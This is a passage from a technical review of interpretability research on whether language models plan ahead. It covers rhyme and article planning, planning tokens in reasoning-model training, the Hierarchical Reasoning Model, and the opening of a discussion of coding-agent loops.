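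Half of a double dissociation would be fairly easy to test in the controllers. A researcher could disrupt how the first half of the network infers subgoals, then set a subgoal at mid-depth and see whether the model still walks there. If it did, execution would have survived damage to the choice of destination. The disruption would have to leave intact the information about walls and positions, which the later layers also need. The opposite test would be less informative in the transformer because, as in the chess network, damage to later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model reads a fixed record.

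The records also limit what the study can show about how levels arise. The ant's expert was built with two levels. Its shortest paths were calculated for it, and it learned the joint movements. Representing destinations separately from movements probably helps a model predict this expert, because the expert itself kept them separate. Language models also learn from records of goal-directed agents, in their case people, but human text has no fixed list of four subgoals and no clear point where one ends and the next begins.

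## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, so researchers know roughly what the writer is aiming at and where it will appear. This is hard to tell in most text. They can then ask whether a language model chooses the rhyme before it starts the line, and whether the rest of the line leads up to it.

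Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began this line of work. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had set out to show that the model didn't plan, and expected to find that it wrote word by word and picked a rhyme only at the end of the line.

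Researchers examined the model's internal activity with a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model but breaks its activity into features. Only a few features are active at once, and each tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped to produce "rabbit" at the end of the line. They also promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like" in the middle.

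When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Of the positions they tried in the carrot poem, this kind of change worked only at the line break.

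This result meets both conditions of Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because the representation of "rabbit" affects both the final word and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are private, so later studies have looked for the same kind of planning in open models.

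### From "accountant" back to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen started with a much shorter horizon. They studied five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One prompt is the introduction's "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by a complete example sentence about a biologist. In the largest of the five models, they traced how the coming noun leads to the right article:

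1. The description of the job activates features that stand for "accountant".
2. Those features activate others that make the model more likely to write "accountant", or a word beginning with "acc".
3. These in turn activate features that promote the article "an".
4. The model writes "an", and then the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features matter. In examples that a model got right, they set such features to zero, which made "an" less likely. In examples that it got wrong, they raised them to five times their usual strength, which made "an" much more likely. Amplifying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which is far more common. A model can write "a" by default, and the upcoming noun seems to matter only when that default is wrong.

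Hanna and Ameisen give evidence against two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, without the third step. But when the researchers froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the interventions did much less. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single stored phrase, and so makes one choice rather than two. But similar planning features also appeared in a counting task, where the model is told that there were 5 dogs and 4 left, and has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number, and "is 1 dog" is much less plausible as a stored phrase.

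The ability grows with scale. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was needed. In the counting task, smaller models got the number right but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their failures don't come from an inability to work out the content. When the two middle-sized models failed to write "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded, so the mechanism seems to be present in them but unreliable.

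The evidence for planning also varies by language. In Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" has to match the gender of the coming noun, the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. The evidence was stronger in Chinese, where a noun often needs a particular measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen took ten such sentences and swapped the planning features between them. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20% to 52.2% of cases, depending on the model, and the rate was generally higher in larger models.

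### Where the model keeps the rhyme

An article comes just before its noun, while a rhyme may be eight or so tokens away when the line begins. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for planning over this longer distance in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used steering instead of a transcoder. To move a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", for example, they calculated

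*v* = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines)

from 85 first lines of each kind, and added *v* to the residual stream at one token and one network layer.

Maar and colleagues steered 23 language models at the last word of the first line, and the rhyme changed in all of them. In one example, Google's Gemma 2 9B follows a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is present in all 23 models, including the smallest, which have 1 billion parameters.

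However, the last word of the first line is a poor place to test for a plan, because it also supplies the sound that the second line has to match. If a model generated the second line without planning its rhyme and used the first line only when it reached the final word, changing the activity at "wing" would still change the rhyme, much as editing the word itself would. The line break is a better place to test, because it has no sound of its own. If activity there controls the rhyme, the model must have moved the information to that position before it began the line.

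Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested both positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, beginning with probes. As a control, they trained some probes on ordinary text to predict the token that the model would write a given number of places ahead. At eight places, these probes did no better than guessing from token frequency. In the couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than guessing from frequency would, so the result isn't one that any text would produce.

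A probe could read the rhyme at the line break more easily in larger models. Ma and Rui measured how much better the probe did there than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the other two model families, only the largest model had a gap clearly above zero.

They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They ran a model on two first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activity from the second run into the first. The table shows how often the model ended its line with the new rhyme when they replaced the activity at one position in every layer.

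| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The two columns can add up to more than 100% because a change at the last word also affects what later reaches the line break. Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, patching the line break had a substantial effect in only one, Gemma-3-27B, and worked at most 7% of the time in the others. A probe can read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but those models take it from the last word when they write.

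Patching one layer of Gemma-3-27B at a time showed where influence over the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break. In early layers, patching the last word is very effective. Around layer 30 of 62, its effect drops sharply and the effect of patching the line break rises, which Ma and Rui call a handoff. The line break's effect peaks at layer 33, where patching it produces the new rhyme at a rate of 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. The effect is clear, but its size could be quite different for other couplets.

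Five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of any one head at the line break had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing all five produced the new rhyme in 46% of cases. A stricter test, which changed only the information these heads took from the last word, produced it in 57%, about nine tenths of the 63% that Ma and Rui got by replacing everything at the best layer. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

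The studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break and found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In every other model, steering worked well only at the last word. The conclusions "planning from 1 billion parameters" and "a planning site in only one model" differ mostly because they describe different positions in the text.

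Even Gemma 3 27B can rhyme without the copy at the line break. Maar and colleagues found that the model still rhymed well when they blocked later tokens from attending to either the line break or the last word, and failed only when they blocked both. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such cases, where either of two parts is enough and damaging only one has little visible effect. "Handoff" is therefore slightly too strong a word, since the model can still use the original.

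### Small models and a second case of unused information

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result about the line break in four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked at only one position, as in Claude, but that position was nearly always the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. Steering in random directions also had its largest effect there, though a far smaller one. If steering works at only one position, that position may therefore be the one closest to the output and not the one where the model chooses the rhyme.

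In another test, the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to write the whole line. Steering the model towards a given word at the line break made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. The choice of features could explain this, because Jacopin selected them by the words they promote, and such features may affect only the next token. Anthropic's researchers had instead traced the causes of the finished rhyme. Jacopin therefore also ran a test without features, replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

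Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's result applies, not as a refutation. That seems fair, since Ma and Rui also found nothing at the line break in most of the much larger models.

Hanna and Ameisen report a similar difference between the information a probe can detect and the information a model uses. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. But when they replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to another animal, the other animal appeared in less than 10% of cases in every model they tested. Choosing the animal early would also have helped the models little, because the description in a phrase like "a small, curious fox" would suit many animals equally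 well.

### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

A model could store a rhyme at the line break but not use it until the last word. To show planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, one must also show that the stored rhyme shapes the rest of the line.

A study of couplets found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model mostly did not choose a rhyme before writing the line. The model rhymed about 60% of the time, and it seemed to do so by looking back at the first line late in the second. It begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark this point become active and direct attention to the end of the first line. Features for the sound, such as "-ayed", then become active in the second line too, and eventually produce a rhyming word.

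Separate experiments tested the parts of this account. Strengthening the near-end features early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens sooner. In those same models, suppressing the features cut the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets that every one of them had previously rhymed correctly.

To test planning itself, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain. But the changed words didn't prepare for the new rhyme much better than the original ones. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and let the steered model supply it again, the model was about as likely to produce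 the new rhyme after either set of words.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and asked the model to complete what was left. For example, they tested whether the model would still complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" when it could no longer see the earlier "brick". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they produced the original rhyme from unsteered lines.

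Maar and colleagues require only that the line make its rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen require the changed words to suit the new rhyme better than the old words did. The interventions also differ, which may matter more. Hanna and Ameisen chose features that respond to a sound across many words. Maar and colleagues used average differences between whole lines, which probably also contain some of the rhyming words' meaning. A model steered towards "light", "night" and "bright" might start to write about light, and a line about light will tend to end in one of those words even if the model never planned its ending. Repeating the deletion test with directions that carry only sound would show how much of the effect comes from meaning.

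Open models may also represent the coming rhyme less specifically than Claude does. When Maar and colleagues steered towards one word within a rhyme family, such as "night" rather than "light", its probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than when they steered between families. A model that represents only the sound can prepare less of the line than one that represents the word. Someone who intends to write "rabbit" can set up a comparison with a hungry animal, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the line must end in "-it".

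Hanna and Ameisen did find signs that models prepare for single words over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a coming word, such as "night", became active before a phrase like "in the night". When they strengthened such features in the middle of simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a fitting phrase that included the word. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and were clearly adapted to it.

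### How far ahead, and how many routes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compares tasks other than rhyming that need different amounts of foresight. The researchers trained small language models on an artificial grammar and a path-finding puzzle, then measured how much a model's activity before it starts to answer has in common with its activity as it produces each later token.

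Raw activity has too many dimensions for this, so they trained another network to compress each block of activity into one of a limited number of codes. They then counted how often codes *a* and *b* occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the codes are independent, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If there are two equally likely codes on each side and they always match, the total is log 2, or one bit. Because the compression discards information, only comparisons within one task mean much.

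In the grammar task, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value ten tokens later. It fell much less in the path-finding task, where the model receives a list of connections between numbered points and has to write a route from point 1 to point 2. On short routes, with two intermediate points, the model's activity before answering shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point than with the choice of the first. The model may be working backwards from the goal, or the connections may leave less doubt about the second intermediate point.

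Each puzzle had two correct routes and one decoy route, none of which shared any points. When the model solved a puzzle, its earlier activity contained more information about the correct route it hadn't taken than about the decoy. The ratio was 7.60 for short routes and 1.45 for longer ones, on which the model was also much less accurate.

This is weak evidence that a language model can represent more than one course of action, which the rhyme studies on open models don't show. But it is only a correlation, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change the model's activity to see whether the route changed. The information about the unused route may be left over from reading connections that any solution would require. It also doesn't show that the model compared the two routes before choosing one, the same problem that came up with Cruz's chess puzzles.

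### A goal held in place, or a separate level?

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B can represent a rhyme several tokens before they write it, and the representation affects what they write. A transformer keeps its activity at earlier tokens available to later ones, so a rhyme stored at the line break remains available throughout the next line. The chess network did not keep activity from one move to the next in this way.

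Gemma 2 9B appears to use separate parts to store the rhyme, retrieve it and choose words that fit it. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second. They influence the output mainly at a few points, usually late in the line. In four couplets, copying only these heads' activity from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next token. Later feed-forward steps turn the rhyme into particular words.

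Storing a goal isn't enough to count as planning, though. A planner, as the introduction uses the word, chooses a sequence of several actions, and here the model has chosen only how the line will end. The open models' couplets give no evidence that the models compare possible endings by what each would require. Claude comes closest, with "rabbit" and "habit" active together, but the experiments don't show how it chose between them. If the model writes the rest of the line word by word, guided by a stored rhyme, a single process would explain the result without a separate planning level.

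Hanna and Ameisen's couplet experiments may show the beginnings of a double dissociation between choosing a rhyme and composing the line. When they suppressed the near-end features, the models stopped rhyming but their lines stayed fluent, as far as a reader could judge. When they strengthened the same features, the models sometimes forced in rhymes at the expense of sense, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". But both effects come from one set of features, and overstimulating those features is different from damaging another part of the model. Completing the dissociation would require finding activity whose removal spoils the sentence but leaves the choice of rhyme intact.

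In the same experiments, the sound features determine which rhyme appears, and the near-end features affect how soon it appears. This separation of goal from timing resembles that in the Sokoban network, where the map of arrows contained no timing and another process had to find the next move. In the couplets, however, the second process determines when the model uses the goal and doesn't work out the steps towards it.

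Studies so far have found different machinery in different tasks, which is evidence against a single general planner in language models. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions. A different head, in layer 39, matters there, even though steering towards an answer such as "elephant" also changes the article before it. In Qwen-3, choosing "an" for "accountant" and finding a rhyme involve different circuits, and a model can prepare for the noun without preparing for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen describe these as piecemeal abilities, which a model acquires where they are common and useful enough in its training text. The circuits have a similar structure, in which features for the goal activate features for the words that lead to it. That might be a general way of solving such problems, but it isn't a shared component that one could remove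 to stop all planning.

These conclusions may not hold for the most capable current models. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and most of the measures improved with size. Training could matter as much as size. During ordinary next-token training, a model that predicts "a" because it hasn't prepared for "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict the noun, so training penalizes the failure to plan only slightly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to predict several tokens at once and found no consistent difference in planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output would create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

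## Planning and execution in the written reasoning of language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on their own output, which Hanna and Ameisen expected to create more pressure to plan. The resulting transcripts look organised. A model solving a maths problem may write "Let's try a different approach" and then several lines of algebra, so the sentence seems to set a strategy and the algebra seems to carry it out. If this is right, researchers can read the planning and execution levels in the text without decoding them from the model's activity.

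### Sorting tokens into planning and execution

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, made this division measurable. They reasoned that strategic phrases are reusable, so the same ones should turn up in solutions to many different problems. Starting from a large set of successful solutions, they:

1. extracted phrases of three to five words and grouped those with similar meanings;
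2. counted how many solutions contained at least one phrase from each group;
3. kept the top 20% of groups by this count.

Any token inside one of the remaining phrases is a planning token. Every other token is an execution token, including formatting and ordinary wording.

Wang and colleagues then followed eight models through reinforcement learning and describe two overlapping phases. In the first, the models became more confident about execution tokens. Their perplexity on these tokens, which measures how much a text surprises a model, fell sharply and then levelled off. In the second, the models used a wider variety of strategic phrases. The measure for this is semantic entropy:

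*H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) log *p*(*g*)

Here *p*(*g*) is the share of phrase *g* among all the strategic phrases the model writes. Semantic entropy is zero if the model always uses the same phrase, and two bits if it uses four phrases equally often. As semantic entropy rose, answers became longer and more accurate, while the variety of steps that followed a given strategic phrase stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models first master procedure and then improve mainly by exploring strategies.

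The first phase was short or absent in several models that were already capable. Llama-3.1-8B-Base never moved on to the second phase, and its accuracy stagnated and eventually fell.

If strategy is the bottleneck, training should improve when it concentrates on planning tokens. Wang and colleagues tested this by modifying GRPO, which makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's reward is above average and less likely if it is below. The difference from the average is called the advantage, *A*. Their method, HICRA, replaces *A* with *A* + 0.2|*A*| for planning tokens and leaves it unchanged for the others. For example, if a model solves a problem once in four attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantage is 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. HICRA changes these to 0.9 and −0.2 for planning tokens, so training encourages them more after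 a success and discourages them less after a failure.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.4 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain of 4.6 points over GRPO in the first row amounts to between one and two problems. HICRA also did better on most other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that HICRA failed to help Llama because a model gains little from exploring more plans if it can't execute them reliably. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, four of HICRA's six scores are identical to those of a different training method, which may be a copying error.

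### Is the division true by definition?

One objection is that Wang and colleagues found planning tokens because they had defined some tokens as planning. Their seemingly automatic procedure selects common phrases, which aren't necessarily strategic. Their published list contains "let's try a different angle" and "the plan is to", but also "so", "but", "thus", "now" and "okay". They expected strategic phrases to appear in many solutions but only rarely within each one, and the procedure's three steps don't check whether they are rare within each solution.

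The definition doesn't guarantee that the two groups will behave differently during training, so the two phases are a real finding about these tokens, but they may have a simpler explanation. Only one number can correctly follow "17 × 3 =", whereas many words can follow "so". Training for correct answers should therefore make a model's predictions more certain in calculations than in linking phrases, even if those phrases have nothing to do with strategy. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis after dropping a random 30% of their phrases and found almost the same curves, so the result doesn't depend on particular phrases. A list of equally common phrases with no strategic meaning would have been a better comparison.

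Their error analysis has a similar weakness. Strategic mistakes declined more than other mistakes during training, but another language model, GPT-4o, classified the mistakes.

The gains from HICRA are harder to dismiss, because the scores depend on correct answers rather than on anyone's labels. But none of the main baselines gives extra credit to randomly chosen tokens. HICRA also raises the total advantage, in addition to shifting emphasis to planning tokens. In the example above, the four ordinary advantages add up to zero, while the four modified ones add up to 0.3. The method therefore pushes a model to write the listed phrases more often, whether or not they helped. That could explain some of the greater variety of strategic phrases that Wang and colleagues found under HICRA.

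### Choosing tokens by their influence

One way to avoid the objection is to select tokens without considering their meaning. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, did this using attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes a new one. They scored each token by how much attention it received from tokens roughly 10 to 100 places later. On 70 maths problems, they replaced high-scoring or low-scoring tokens with other likely tokens and let the model continue. In 87.14% of trials, the new continuation shared fewer words with the original after a change to a high-scoring token than after a change to a low-scoring one. The average overlap was 0.534 for high-scoring tokens and 0.631 for low-scoring tokens, so the difference was consistent but not very large.

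Li and colleagues also found that, at the start of a new phrase, the model tends to attend to text further back than usual. They call this preplanning. A highly influential token, or anchor, appears at that point or just afterwards in 52.5% of cases, compared with 36.9% expected by chance.

Their training experiments include the comparison missing from Wang and colleagues'. They multiplied the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5 for both successes and failures, so the rule doesn't favour those tokens overall. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 39.4% over five maths benchmarks. The average was 39.6% with extra weight on random tokens, 42.1% on influential tokens, and 43.2% on a combination of preplanning tokens and anchors, but only 33.1% on the least influential tokens. In a number puzzle, however, extra weight on random tokens raised the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base from 52.6% to 55.0%,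 so part of the gain from such methods can come from amplifying any tokens.

These results support the idea that a few tokens steer the rest, but not the division that Wang and colleagues drew, because Li and colleagues' anchors include intermediate results, which Wang and colleagues would count as execution. Attention may also be an imperfect guide to influence. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which traces paths from the prompt to the answer for a similar purpose, argues that raw attention isn't enough.

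### Replacing one sentence at a time

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that strategic sentences matter. The study used 20 solutions by DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard maths problems. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by function, such as generating a plan, recalling a fact or computing something. These labels again depend on meaning, but a separate experiment measured how much each sentence mattered.

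For each sentence, the researchers let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set they kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. The importance of a sentence is the distance between the two sets of final answers:

importance = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[*p*(answer | different sentence) ‖ *p*(answer | original sentence)]

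*D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and doesn't need a leading zero. The model's chances of reaching 19 decline until the thirteenth sentence, where it decides to convert the number to decimal first. They then rise steeply, although the conversion itself takes many more sentences.

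Across all the solutions, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the greatest importance. But when Bogdan and colleagues used an older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, sentences that computed something had the largest effect. The two results are consistent if the calculation is necessary but the model will almost certainly do it once it has chosen the method. The outcome then depends on the choice of method, even though the model can't give the answer until it has done the calculation.

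This is a real functional difference between kinds of sentence, and the labels didn't guarantee it. But the main analysis covers only one model and ten problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. Strategy can make more difference on such problems than on ones the model always solves. A later study, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), also supports this distinction. When a reasoning model supplied the tokens at a few positions, planning words were over-represented among them. But that study identified planning by matching keywords and left out words that matched neither of its two categories.

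### Is there a plan behind the text?

When a model writes out a strategy, it may have already worked out its whole course, or it may be deciding each step as it gets there. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by training probes, small networks that predict three things from the model's internal activity at each point in its reasoning: the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. They tested 12 tasks on two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks. They expected the second model to show about as much planning as they could hope to find.

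In one task, Parity, the models count through a sequence in writing to determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times. With one digit still to count, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. In a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer likewise became readable only once the model had traced the path.

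On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes could often detect the answer within the first few tokens. But this early signal was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when told not to reason, so Xu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression, not the result of a plan. They could still use it to decide when to skip the reasoning. Doing so whenever the signal was strong skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions and no Parity questions, and lowered accuracy over all the tasks by 0.03 points.

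The other probes also detected little foresight. In the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. It fell less in tasks like Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Reasoning length was mostly unpredictable, except where it simply grew with question length.

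Xu and colleagues conclude that the models are short-sighted and mainly prepare their next steps. This seems right for results but is less clear for strategies, because a plan doesn't have to include its outcome. Someone who intends to count the sevens and then check whether the total is even has a complete plan for Parity without knowing the answer. None of the three probes looked for a choice of method, such as converting to decimal, the kind of decision that mattered most in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment. The probes might therefore have missed a plan that specified a method but not its result. They also can't show which of the readable information the models used.

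### A network with two levels built in

The transcripts contain planning sentences and execution sentences, but they don't show separate parts for the two. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, writes no reasoning but has a slow module meant for abstract planning and a fast one meant for detailed computation. It has only 27 million parameters and solves puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids.

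Each module is a small transformer with its own internal state. In each cycle, the fast state *z*<sub>L</sub> changes several times and the slow state *z*<sub>H</sub> then changes once:

*z*<sub>L</sub> ← *f*<sub>L</sub>(*z*<sub>L</sub>, *z*<sub>H</sub> + *x*)

*z*<sub>H</sub> ← *f*<sub>H</sub>(*z*<sub>H</sub>, *z*<sub>L</sub>)

Here *x* is the puzzle. The network produces its answer from *z*<sub>H</sub> after a few cycles. An outer loop then repeats the whole process up to 16 times, so that the network can revise its answer.

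The designers' evidence for a hierarchy is that training made the two states different. By one measure, activity after training occupied 89.95 dimensions in the slow state and 30.22 in the fast one, compared with 40.75 and 42.09 before training. This shows that the modules specialised in some way, but not that one of them plans.

The two modules contributed little to HRM's performance. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* and measured 32% on hidden tasks, compared with the 41% its designers had reported on public ones. An ordinary transformer of the same size, with the same training, came within about 5 points of HRM, even though HRM used more computation. The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. In *Hierarchical Reasoning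 Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the depth of the fast one. The resulting model performed as well or slightly better and trained in less than half the time. ARC Prize reports that a later design with a single network of about 7 million parameters reached roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1, although this design still keeps separate states for its answer and its intermediate work.

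A module could do the planning when it is present even if the model can score well without it. Rodrigues and Kang examined what each module does by disturbing its state (*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, 2026). In Sudoku, the slow state seems to contain the developing solution. Freezing it after the start reduced the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect.

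The roles looked different in mazes. Rodrigues and Kang replaced one state with the corresponding state from another maze. Replacing the fast state destroyed 43% to 56% of valid paths from the fifth repetition of the outer loop onwards. Replacing the slow state did little until the last repetition, when it destroyed 26%. The path under construction therefore seems to be mostly in the fast state, and the slow state matters mainly at the end, when the network reads its answer from it.

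In the robot study by Yamashita and Tani, a difference in speed produced a division between sequencing movements and generating them. The same kind of difference in HRM didn't determine which module did what. Rodrigues and Kang also didn't find a small set of planning features in either module's state. Probes could read facts about the puzzles, with accuracy reaching about 90% or more, but removing the directions the probes relied on did no more damage than removing random ones.

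HRM may not improve a plan step by step. Its errors decline smoothly when averaged over many Sudokus. But Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed single puzzles and found that the errors usually stay level for many repetitions and then vanish all at once. The network could also fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell. Ren and Liu think it guesses at a stable solution and sometimes gets stuck on a wrong one.

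### What a level in the text can establish

On several of the five questions from the introduction, written reasoning resembles the list of steps in the two-part coding agent. A person can read and edit the strategy in both. Replacing a strategic sentence in the reasoning changes what follows, and strategic sentences stay available to the model until the end.

But the list had a separate author. In a reasoning model, the same weights produce "Let's convert to decimal" and the multiplication that comes next. The first sentence can govern the second simply because the model reads everything it has written so far. One undivided process that writes a token, reads it back and writes another would be enough to give some sentences a strategic role. The coffee-making network had to hold its context in fifty hidden units, and a reasoning model can put much of its context on the page, but neither arrangement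 requires a separate planner. (Whether writing the context down also changes what an agent plans internally is a different matter.)

Some studies have found parts of models that correspond to the division between planning and execution. *Thought Anchors* identified attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones where the model plans, checks or reconsiders. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) describes heads, mostly in deeper layers, whose activity distinguishes straightforward reasoning from reasoning that changes course. In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), the tokens that stood out at layer 20 were mainly words about the subject, while those at layer 30 were mainly words that organise the argument.

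These findings are suggestive, but a head that responds to "wait" may only be detecting that the model has changed course. Also, choosing a bad method and carrying out a good one badly both lower accuracy, so the drop in accuracy after removing heads doesn't show whether planning or execution was impaired.

Planning and execution are unusually easy to separate in text, because a damaged model and an intact one can each write part of the same solution. If the damaged model calculates correctly from the intact model's strategies, but the intact model fails when it follows the damaged model's strategies, then the damage is to planning. Different damage that impairs calculation but spares strategy would complete the double dissociation. Replacing sentences in a solution can't substitute for this test, because it changes the text the model reads but not the mechanisms that wrote it.

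## Language-model agents acting step by step: how long an internal plan lasts

A reasoning model writes one continuous text to solve a maths problem, whereas an agent fixing a bug works in rounds, each of which returns results it couldn't have known in advance. A plan from the first round matters only if it still affects the agent's actions several rounds later.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these rounds for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to print a file. The program runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. One request from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each request to the model is stateless, meaning it contains the whole history,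 so the server doesn't have to store the previous request.

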